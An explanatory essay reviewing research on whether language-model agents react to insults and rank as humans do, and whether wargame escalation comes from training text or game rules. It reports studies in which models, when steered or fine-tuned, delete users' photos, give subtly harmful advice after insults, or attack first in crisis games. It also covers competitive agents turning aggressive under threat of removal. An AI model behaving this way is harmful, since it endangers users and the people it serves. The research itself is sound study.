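# Do language-model agents inherit human sensitivity to status from their training text?

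## What status sensitivity is and how it could be measured in a language model

Status sensitivity is a change in behaviour caused by a slight or by information about rank when the material stakes stay the same. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long studied it in people, who often accept a loss to answer an insult or keep their place. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human writing that is full of such behaviour. Companies now use these models as agents, systems that choose actions over several steps instead of only answering questions. The question is whether these agents react to slights as people do, and whether they escalate conflicts as a result. Such a reaction might come from the training text, or it might come from the goals and rules of the games researchers use to test the models, such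 as simulated nuclear crises. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant may also weaken or change the reaction.

A gas deal between Mexico and the United States shows what human sensitivity to status can look like and why it is hard to identify with certainty. In 1977 Pemex, the Mexican state oil company, signed a letter of intent to sell natural gas to six American companies at $2.60 per thousand cubic feet. *Mexican Gas* (Fagen and Nau, 1978) describes a seller so eager that it began building the pipeline before the US government had approved the price. The US government rejected the price, saying it could not pay Mexico 44 cents more than it paid Canada. According to Time's *Mexico Joins Oil's Big Leagues*, the episode opened "all the old wounds" of Mexico's earlier fight with foreign oil companies. Robert Ajemian, the magazine's Washington bureau chief, reported in *Secretary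 Schlesinger's abrasive tactics can cause trouble* that the American energy secretary had alienated the whole Mexican government. President José López Portillo later agreed to sell at $3.40, but in August 1979 he ordered a last-minute price rise, and the talks broke off.

Wounded pride could explain the walk-out, but so could political calculation. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Information Cable* (1979) on the break-off, López Portillo thought the Carter administration was politically finished and hoped for better terms on investment, trade or immigration from its successor. Either motive leads to the same walk-out. Measuring status sensitivity would require rerunning August 1979 with a more courteous energy secretary, which is impossible.

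### Status and reputation for resolve

Status is a party's rank in the respect of others. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), a review of research on why states fight, links status to deference, meaning that a high-status state can expect lower-ranked states to give way to its interests. Status therefore brings material advantages, and a party may want it only for those. The status motive, in the strict sense, is the value a party places on status beyond those advantages.

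A slight is an act or remark that treats a party as lower in rank than it claims to be. Humiliation is a severe, usually public slight. A rank cue is any information, offensive or not, about who ranks higher, such as a job title, a place on a leaderboard or a message telling a party that it is behind.

A reputation for resolve is others' belief that a party will carry out its threats. It is easy to confuse with status because both give the party a reason not to back down. The reputation is useful in later disputes, where an opponent who expects firmness is more likely to concede.

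Two cases show the difference between caring about status and caring about a reputation for resolve. In the first, a buyer offers a good price in a one-off purchase but calls the seller a nobody. The two will never meet again, and no future customer will hear of the remark. A seller who cares only about a reputation for resolve takes the money, since refusing would impress no one who matters later, but one who cares about status may refuse. In the second, a courteous buyer who plainly looks up to the seller asks for a discount while a dozen future customers look on. The sale would still be profitable. A seller protecting a reputation for resolve has a reason to refuse, because each of them may ask for the same discount, while one who cares about status can agree because the request shows no disrespect.

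An insult that no one else hears is an imperfect test of status sensitivity, though. Dafoe and colleagues point out that status depends on what others observe, and that a humiliation usually does more damage when the witnesses know that others saw it too. After a private insult, the seller loses only the buyer's respect, so a seller who ignores it might still care a good deal about rank. A better test would add witnesses whose good opinion the seller may want but who will never trade with, or talk to, anyone the seller deals with.

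Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that anyone can tell whether real leaders want status for its own sake or for its uses. The most effective threats are automatic, so a person who flares up at every insult, even when it does not help them, may still benefit from that disposition on average. This seems right, so although an experiment can show what triggers the reaction, for instance whether it still occurs with no future opponents in view, that alone cannot show why anyone has the disposition.

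### Two human yardsticks

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real responders often reject one. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejections were more common when the offered share or the total was smaller. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes a group of Kenyan farmers in which almost half rejected offers of 30%.

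Such a rejection is costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another's. It is weaker evidence about status, because CORE Econ lists dislike of inequality, reciprocity and social norms as possible motives, and a low offer gives the responder less money as well as less respect. To isolate the effect of the slight, an experimenter would have to keep the offer at 30% and change only the message that came with it.

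*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) came closer to that. The researchers recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the American South or North. They expected the southerners to share the norms of a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. As a student walked down a hallway, with nothing material at stake, an accomplice of the researchers bumped him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole".

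In one experiment the students then finished a story in which a man at a party sees a rival try to kiss his fiancée. Of the insulted southerners, 75% wrote an ending in which the man injured the rival or threatened to, compared with 20% of the southerners who had not been insulted. Among northerners, the figures were 41% with the insult and 55% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. In another experiment a second accomplice, 6 feet 3 inches tall and 250 pounds, walked straight at the student down a hallway with room for only one. Southerners gave way when he was 108 inches away if they had not been insulted, and 37 inches away if they had. For northerners, the distances were 75 inches without the insult and 59 with it.

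Students in the hallway experiment also guessed what another man thought of them. Southerners who knew that he had seen the insult expected him to rate them as less manly, though their ratings of themselves did not change. This fits a concern with how other people rank them. On most measures, however, unwitnessed insults had as much effect as witnessed ones. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to a weak manipulation, since the witnesses were strangers whom the student would never see again, but it could also be evidence against any motive that needs an audience.

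The effect was also narrow. Insulted southerners were no more hostile than other participants in word puzzles or in stories where the affront was ambiguous. The students were a well-off group at a single university, where southerners were a minority. For work on language models, the most important result is probably the difference between regions. People have no single reaction to an insult that a model could copy, and human writing includes both indifferent and aggressive responses.

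### What a model is, and what it might do with a slight

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. For example, if it receives the opening of a duel scene, it writes the duel. During post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, and rewards for finished tasks, until it behaves as an assistant or an agent.

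Post-training gives the model a default persona, the character it plays, which is usually a polite and helpful assistant. The user then writes a prompt, the instructions and background the model reads before it responds. The prompt may set a different persona, such as the president of a proud and encircled country. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to strengthen or weaken a concept.

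"Models are sensitive to insults" can mean three things. A model can describe the human reaction, for example by giving a sensible answer when asked how a general would take being called a coward. It can portray the reaction in a character, for example by writing the general's furious reply. Or it can act on the reaction in a task of its own, for example by rejecting a good offer for spare parts because the supplier mocked it. Only the third is status sensitivity in an agent. Any system that predicts human text well should be able to describe and portray the reaction, so success at either is poor evidence of how the model will act in its own tasks.

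The Michigan experiments include both kinds of measure. Finishing the party story measures portrayal, and holding one's course in the hallway measures action. The insult affected both among the southerners. In a language model, an insult may change the stories it writes without changing how it acts, because models are first trained to continue text, including stories.

Portraying an emotion can also affect a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small language model, choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and induced fear in two ways. When the prompt told the model to be afraid, it hardly ever gambled, whatever the odds. Its written reasoning stayed calm, and in the paper's example it avoids the gamble because the user wants it to show fear. Steering the model towards fear had smaller and less reliable effects, but its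 choices still depended on the odds, as people's do, and its reasoning took on a frightened tone. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

These gambles involved fear rather than humiliation, and they had no opponent. Still, a model that retaliates after a prompt has told it to be a proud ruler may likewise be following an instruction. It is hard to separate a persona's reactions from the model's own, since the default assistant is a persona too. One workable rule is to check whether the prompt asked for the reaction. If the prompt named only a job and the model retaliates anyway, the reaction came from training or from the situation.

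### The controlled test

An experimenter can do with a model what nobody could do with López Portillo. The same crisis or bargain runs many times, because a model's output varies by chance, with a slight in half of the runs and none in the rest. Payoffs, information and future opponents stay fixed. Escalation is a move to a more hostile or costly action than the one before, and the measure is the difference in how often it happens:

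D = P(escalation, with slight) − P(escalation, without slight)

A model's D means little unless it is compared with people's D on the same task. In the Michigan story task, if violent endings are counted instead of escalation, D is 55 percentage points for southerners and −14 for northerners. A model with a D of 20 would seem less reactive than the southerners but more reactive than the northerners.

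Information is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because an insult can also signal what the opponent will do next. An opponent who calls a country weak may be about to attack it, so arming in response could be prudence rather than sensitivity to status. To separate the two, researchers could script the opponent's later moves and disclose them to the model in both versions, or compare the insult with an equally hostile message that doesn't mention rank. Rude words could also have an effect of their own, because quarrels in the training text often begin with them. A version in which the opponent swears about something unrelated, such as the weather, would measure that effect.

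Rank cues raise the same difficulty. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) introduced one copy of a model as a "senior expert and team leader" and another as a "junior trainee", then measured how often each moved its rating of a film review towards the other's. This test usefully measures the model's behaviour rather than what it says about status. But an expert is more likely to be right, so a copy that defers to one may be responding sensibly to expertise rather than to rank.

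The prompt needs to state explicitly that the encounter is the last and that word of it will not spread. Otherwise, the model may respond as if threats build a reputation with future opponents, as they usually do in the world its training text describes.

### A number for wanting to be ahead

Many games contain no insults, only points. For these a simple utility formula helps:

U = own + s × (own − rival)

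Here "own" and "rival" are the two payoffs, and the status weight s is how much a party values being ahead. A party with s = 0 cares only about its own payoff, while for a party with s = 1, a point of lead counts as much as a point of its own payoff.

In an ultimatum game over a total of 1, accepting an offer of x is worth x + s(2x − 1) to the responder, where s is the weight on the difference between the two players' shares. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects when x is below s/(1 + 2s). Rejecting an offer of 30% therefore requires an s above 0.75, and however large s is, the responder never rejects an even split. Similarly, costly punishment, in which a player pays c to take d from a rival, is worthwhile when s exceeds c/(d − c). If paying one point removes three from the rival, any s above 0.5 is enough.

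The formula leaves out respect. Being ahead in points is different from being respected, and an instruction to beat the rival can produce a high s in a model whose choices don't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The formula also has no term for remarks, so with s fixed it predicts the same choice after an insult as after a compliment. An experimenter could let s rise after an insult and estimate the increase, but this would still fail in some cases. Suppose a proposer sneers at the responder and offers 60 out of 100. Accepting leaves the responder 60 richer and 20 ahead of the proposer, so the formula predicts acceptance whenever s is zero or higher. Some people would refuse anyway, and a high s measured in another game would not have predicted their refusal.

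## The case that models take over human reactions to slights from text

Novels, memoirs and online quarrels are full of people who would refuse a favorable deal because the other person insulted them. Some researchers suspect that a language model trained to continue such text also learns to react the same way. They argue that predicting human text requires predicting what insulted or demoted people do, so the model forms internal representations of their reactions. Post-training then builds an assistant out of the characters the model can already portray. In their view, if post-training doesn't cover how to respond to slights, the assistant keeps the human reactions the model learned from text.

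### From predicting people to acting like them

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses a story about a promotion, completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to illustrate why a language model needs to predict people. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story well requires some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. Likewise, a system with no representation of how people react to insults would predict badly whenever one character called another a coward.

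This is hard to dispute, but alone it explains only why models can describe and portray the reaction. The argument also depends on representations carrying over from the characters to the assistant, and some do. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues on features, patterns in a model's activations that track a concept. The features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are strongly active on text in which people behave that way, and when researchers add one of them to the model's activations, the assistant behaves that way too.

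Marks and colleagues argue that models learn to "simulate diverse characters" during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already compared a chatbot to "a performer in improvisational theatre", because it starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. If that is right, an insult both provokes a character and changes which characters fit the conversation. The one being insulted could be a patient clerk or a proud rival.

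The claim about gaps in post-training is the least certain, but it has one good piece of evidence. Training a model in a single habit can also give it other traits of the sort of person who has that habit. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In Marks and colleagues' explanation, training makes the model more likely to act like the sort of character who would have given the trained answers, including that character's other traits. An assistant trained to sound like a distinguished expert might likewise pick up a distinguished expert's touchiness, without anyone having rewarded it.

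Some emotional behaviour in models may come from human text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Claude models have expressed distress at repeated requests for harmful content, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this. They infer that the model predicts what a human in the assistant's position would express, though they are unsure how complete their account is. The inference is plausible, but not knowing of a reward is weak evidence that none exists, and panic over a video game is not a reaction to a slight.

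This explanation may also fit newer agents less well, because developers increasingly reward models for finishing tasks. The LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* raises the question of whether models will stay persona-like as this kind of training grows. An agent shaped mostly by such rewards would presumably be less influenced by the characters in its training text.

### Which text, and which reaction

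Barkett's thesis applies the argument directly to status. It starts from the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway's observation that status is visible almost everywhere in social life. Human writing is therefore bound to contain hierarchies, and models trained on it "may reproduce human social dynamics", including by forming hierarchies of their own. But training on a pattern guarantees only that a model can predict it. Much of how people respond to status is also deference, so a model that copied all of it would defer to superiors as well as react angrily to disrespect.

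In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) make a related argument about why models so often escalate in simulated nuclear crises. They say the strategic writing available for training is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". Its classic authors, among them Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer people have written about how to keep a conventional war from going nuclear, or how to end a war after limited nuclear use. Panda and Reddie add that writers in this field prize victory over defeat.

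They also point out that governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat. The private meetings in which officials question those threats probably leave little trace in training text. This implies that a model could end up more hawkish than the leaders whose speeches it learned from.

However, such text would mainly pass on a concern with reputation for resolve, not with status. A model that learned its strategy from Schelling might ignore a private insult. Panda and Reddie don't claim to explain reactions to insults, and they call reasoning about how models weigh these influences "fraught with uncertainty". In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) reply that the games' objectives could explain the escalation instead.

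The corpus argument and the persona account also differ over what matters in the training text. Panda and Reddie focus on the proportions of the text, and they urge strategists to write more about tolerating defeat, partly so that models will learn from it. On the persona account, it matters too what kind of character shows the behavior. Many pages about belligerent generals might barely change a polite assistant until a prompt casts it as a general.

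### What happens inside a model when someone insults it

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for the internal representation the argument requires. They studied 25 models with publicly available weights, 11 base and 14 post-trained. Their main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain in a broad sense: physical pain, grief and loss, humiliation and exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other five are controls: fear, other negative emotions (such as anger), bad events, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements.

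They appended "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the model's activations at the colon, and computed a direction:

v = mean activation for pain sentences − mean activation for control sentences

Next they removed from v the main ways the control sentences differ from one another, so that v would not pick up unrelated differences. They then scored each new activation by how far it points along v.

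In every model, the direction separated pain sentences from controls. With sentences in natural language, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The direction worked about as well in base models as in post-trained ones, and about as well in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion. This is good evidence that pretraining alone produces a representation of being hurt.

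It is weaker evidence about humiliation in particular, because v captures what five kinds of pain have in common. The direction also overlaps with general unpleasantness. When Tagliabue and colleagues built all their directions against neutral sentences only, the directions for pain and negative emotion had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. A direction that contrasted humiliation with equally painful grief would be more useful for studying status.

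The researchers then scored 420 short conversations in standard deviations from each model's average. Conversations where the user mistreated the model averaged +0.43, those where the user described their own suffering averaged −0.60, and neutral ones averaged −0.35. To check whether the hostile words alone caused the higher scores, the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users aimed the same abuse at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot".

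| Type of remark | Aimed at the model | Aimed by users at themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| Denial of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 |
| Rude criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 |

Neutral conversations scored −0.36 in this version of the test, so changing the target removed about half of the rise above neutral, and the wording can't explain that half. But users who berate themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the score on its own, so some of the drop may not come from the change of target.

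Belittling the model also activated the pain direction more than threatening its existence did. Gaslighting scored +0.85 and repeated rejection of the model's work +0.72, while threats to shut the model down scored only +0.23. The shutdown threats scored +0.70 on a separate fear direction. This ranking is suggestive because one would expect it if the pain direction tracked something like respect, although gaslighting is a slight only in a loose sense.

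It is unclear whose pain the direction represents. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and measured the direction just before the user's turn, the gap between mistreatment and the other speaker's suffering remained. Giving the model a new identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot, hardly changed the scores for mistreatment. The researchers consider these tests inconclusive, but the results are consistent with the direction tracking how hurt the next speaker is. A model needs to track this to predict the next line of a quarrel. The direction could therefore be used only to portray speakers, with no effect on what an agent does.

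### From representation to motive

A model could represent hurt without being moved to act on it. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Tagliabue and colleagues added it to the models' activations while the models completed bland prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. All 25 models produced expressions of distress. At medium strength, the models mostly expressed self-contempt, calling themselves worthless or a failure. Humiliated people say such things too, but self-contempt is not the reaction that leads them to start fights.

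The more striking results come from a test in which models chose between two buttons. The researchers used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, which they first fine-tuned because the original versions mostly answered that an AI feels no pain. The prompt described what each button did. Some buttons deleted the user's photos, and others deleted the weights of another model or of the model itself, with nothing offered in return. With the pain direction added, the two larger models chose these destructive buttons 51–94% of the time, depending on the pairing, compared with 0–5% without it. Random directions of the same strength produced these choices in 8–21% of trials.

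The details of this behavior don't fit lashing out. When the alternative was a switch that did nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the user's photos 75% of the time and its own weights just as often. When the photo button was also described as relieving the model's pain, the model chose it less often, 55% of the time. When asked across several pairings which button would be better to press and which worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

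Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering mainly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm, and that the choices are probably not attempts to escape a painful state. That seems right, and the same details count against revenge as an explanation, since a vengeful agent would presumably spare itself. The effect also appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first.

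The most relevant result for the inheritance argument came from a test without steering. The researchers took 140 conversations in which a user gaslighted, insulted or dismissed the model, and offered it the button that only did harm. The pain direction responds to conversations like these, but the model chose the button in 0 of 560 trials. The researchers acknowledge that destroying someone's family photos is an extreme response to rudeness. Milder retaliation, such as a curt or careless answer, might still occur.

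They also deleted the direction from the models, but in 24 of the 25, replies to hostile users stayed much the same. The exception, the small Gemma 2 2B Instruct, began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. The lack of change in the others doesn't prove much, because the models had shown little distress to begin with.

### Changing the text and measuring the conduct

Even if models act on reactions they learned from text, these could be forgiveness, deference or tact instead of revenge. Nurses, receptionists and diplomats let insults go as part of their jobs. The assistant persona resembles these people more than a duellist, so the persona account may well predict that an insulted assistant stays polite. Researchers would have to change the training text to find out what it contributes.

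Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI, comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations. For the fourth, they added the same share of documents in which AI systems behaved well. The models then answered questions about what an AI should do, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

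The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, the filtered one 31%, the one with added bad examples 51% and the one with added good examples 9%. On questions about situations that the synthetic documents had not covered, the figures were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. The good examples had a large and clearly causal effect. The effect of the bad ones is much less convincing, because it vanished on the new questions and because 51% is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored the content of the options.

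The differences partly survived post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, and the model with added good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Training text can evidently shape later choices, but its effects don't always carry through post-training unchanged. These were also small models answering questions, and the documents were about AI systems, not people being insulted.

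Cocola, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Story Imprinting*, tested a situation much closer to a slight. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character asks another for advice. Both stay polite in most stories, but in some the person asking becomes abusive and the helper, still sounding friendly, starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had a simulated user ask the fine-tuned model for help with new problems, such as an insulin dose or a tripping circuit breaker, and insult the model partway through the conversation.

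With only 100 sabotage stories among the 6,000, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with an insult and in none of the polite ones. If harmful advice counts as escalation, D is 16 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. So a model can learn a way of answering insults from stories about people and apply it as an assistant, without any examples of an assistant doing so.

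Some of the 16% may not be retaliation, however, because an angry user who rejects safe advice can also lead a model to back down and agree to something dangerous. Cocola and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice and the user presented a safe and an unsafe option neutrally. The model with 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, while a model with 2,000 recommended it in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. Retaliation did transfer from the stories, but it took more stories than the 16% suggests.

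The same researchers also tested whose behaviour the assistant adopts. They mixed stories about two kinds of character, each with a different harmless quirk. In one example, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive ones talked about crows. The assistant produced the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a prompt made the model dismissive, it produced the dismissive character's quirk more often than the helpful one's. The assistant also adopted quirks from people associated with elite universities 50% of the time, compared with 22% for otherwise identical people at less prestigious ones. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans.

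This supports the persona account over one based only on the number of hostile and peaceful pages, although arbitrary quirks about bees are hardly traits of a character that the model had already learned. It also suggests that text showing how courteous, knowledgeable advisers respond to insults should affect an assistant more than text showing how duellists and generals do. The reverse should hold when a prompt assigns the assistant a belligerent role.

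The effect may be weaker in ordinary training. When Cocola and colleagues trained a base model on a mixture closer to normal pretraining data, the quirks transferred much more weakly. Before they fine-tuned it, GPT-4.1 had presumably learned from far more than a hundred revenge stories, yet it gave harmful advice in only 0.3% of the conversations with an insult. Perhaps other text had diluted the stories' effect, or their vengeful characters were too unlike an assistant, or post-training had suppressed the tendency to retaliate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

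## The case that goals and game rules produce the escalation

A model may escalate because its instructions or the rules of a game make escalation the sensible move. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest that this explains the results of simulated nuclear crises. They hypothesize that "AI escalation in wargames is a function of game objectives, not model disposition". If they are right, an agent could start a nuclear war without caring about its status.

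### Three games between Red and Blue

League and Dawson had AI players act as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a military crisis over an old and bitter border dispute. In the first game, the players set their own aims. They avoided war over several turns but staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

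The escalation makes sense without any appeal to emotion. A player instructed to win fails if it compromises, even if the same compromise would be a decent result for a player that chooses its own aims.

League and Dawson acknowledge that three set-ups with a few runs each can't separate their explanation from Panda and Reddie's, which attributes the escalation to the training text. Their games also differ in two ways from the tournament in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where models picked from a fixed list of 30 actions in assigned crises. League and Dawson's players wrote moves freely, and in the first two games nobody gave them goals. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They also don't say whether Red kept its tactical weapons in the third game, so the new aim may have had its effect only in combination with the new weapons.

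The first two games also fit badly with the words "not model disposition". The prompt didn't give the player aims in those games, so they had to come from somewhere else. If the peaceful endings held up over many runs, they would be evidence of a fairly peaceful disposition. The aim in the third game is ambiguous. It changes what counts as success, but it may also cast Red as the sort of state that never backs down. On the persona account, a model playing that character could pick up its other traits, including a short temper. A large effect of goals therefore wouldn't rule out inheritance from text.

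The experiment they propose would use one scenario and one fixed version of one model, so that the developer's updates can't change it midway. It would vary whether players write their moves or choose them from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. If the structure of the game turns out to be responsible for the escalation, they write, the earlier studies are "measures of the harness, not the models", where the harness is everything built around the model, such as prompts, rules and menus. This would be worth knowing, and a few hundred runs should be enough to find out. But the design contains no insults, so it could show that goals are enough to produce escalation without showing whether slights add to it.

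### What menus, instructions and rules do

Giving models the option to use nuclear weapons doesn't seem to be enough to make them choose it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, each as a single question with five possible answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models had no opponent to beat over later turns. They chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and the alternatives they gave were mostly close to the listed options.

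Jensen and colleagues also added sentences to the scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This changed the share of nuclear answers (threats and use together) by about 8 percentage points at most. Changing the country had a larger effect. The share was 10% when the models advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. The models may have been following each country's real doctrine or its reputation in the training text. In either case, a country's name gives the models a lot of information that no objective mentions. Menus could still matter in a wargame, where pressure builds over many turns instead of being limited to a single question.

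Instructions can change how much a model escalates even when the model, its available actions and its objectives stay the same. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly reran a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which eight countries, each with assigned objectives, choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Actions score from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. When Mistral-7B, a small model, played every country, the average score was 6.37. It fell to 2.76 when the prompt asked the model to write its thoughts on de-escalation before acting.

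The average also fell to 3.33 when Elbaum and Panter kept the same prompt but made the model's choices less random. This is a problem for every explanation that attributes escalation to motives. If half the escalation disappears when a model keeps to its most likely choices, some of it was probably due to chance. A single unlikely choice can raise the score a lot, because a nuclear strike counts as 60. Larger models may be less erratic.

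*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that rules matter, using a game with no countries in it. Agent A and Agent B repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played each version 20 times. In the basic version, where the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. This rose to 81% with three agents, and to 100% with two agents who knew the game would last exactly ten periods. When two agents could exchange public messages and again didn't know the length, it fell to 42.5%.

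Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had done anything to the other, so these attacks could not have been responses to a slight. GPT-5 explained one such attack by writing that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is reasonable under these rules.

The same games are evidence against the strong view that goals and rules alone produce the escalation, because the models' dispositions evidently matter too. Under identical rules, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, while GPT-5's games ended in war 96% of the time across the four versions.

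The effect of the rules may depend on training text. When the agents knew the length of the game, some wrote out the textbook argument known as backward induction. Period 10 is the last, so neither side has future peace to protect, and each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Knowing this, neither has a reason to keep the peace in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A model could work this out without having seen it, but the argument also appears many times in its training text. Chupilkin's games therefore show that agents can escalate without an insult, but they don't rule out the influence of training text.

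### When a model replays history

Training text can also produce escalation in a simpler way. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The player seems to have been repeating history rather than pursuing an aim or reacting to anyone.

They connect this with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on 11 kinds of task, each in a familiar form and in a form with changed rules. For example, the models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The models usually beat chance on the changed versions but did consistently worse than on the familiar ones.

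Newer models still have trouble keeping to a counterfactual premise. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 open "what if" questions, many about history, politics and war, to six models. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Among answers that scored below 60, the share that strayed from the stated premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for two other models. An answer can stray from the premise without returning to real history, so these shares don't measure how often a model would revert to real events, such as France marching on Moscow.

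A model that recites history has inherited events from its training text rather than motives, but researchers could easily mistake this for status sensitivity. In 1870 France declared war on Prussia after Bismarck published a telegram edited to read like a snub to the French ambassador. A model playing France might declare war at the same point because France did, and would look sensitive to slights. League and Dawson propose starting from the exact historical record and adding departures until the model stops following it. For a test of slights, the simplest precaution is probably to use invented countries and an insult with no famous precedent.

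### The Hunger Game Debate

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of competition without a war or historical setting. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same task over several rounds, and each could read all earlier proposals. The agents had neutral names such as "Agent A" and no assigned characters. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, the agent whose proposal the evaluator adopted. It instructed each agent to put the task first and warned that the loser gets nothing and "will be removed from the platform".

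Another language model scored the answers for four behaviours: puffery (inflated praise of one's own proposal), incendiary tone (alarmist or emotional language), aggressiveness (belittling rivals or their ideas) and sycophancy (excessive flattery of the judge or the other agents). The over-competition score is the average of these four scores. The table shows the results for two tasks with no single right answer, writing persuasive essays and drafting research proposals.

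| Behaviour | Essays, ordinary debate | Essays, threat of removal | Proposals, ordinary debate | Proposals, threat of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puffery | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 2.62 |
| Incendiary tone | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Over-competition (average) | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

The work also got worse. In the essays, a score for how well web searches supported the factual claims fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the measure of topic drift rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. On search questions with a correct answer, which left less room for rhetoric, the over-competition score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

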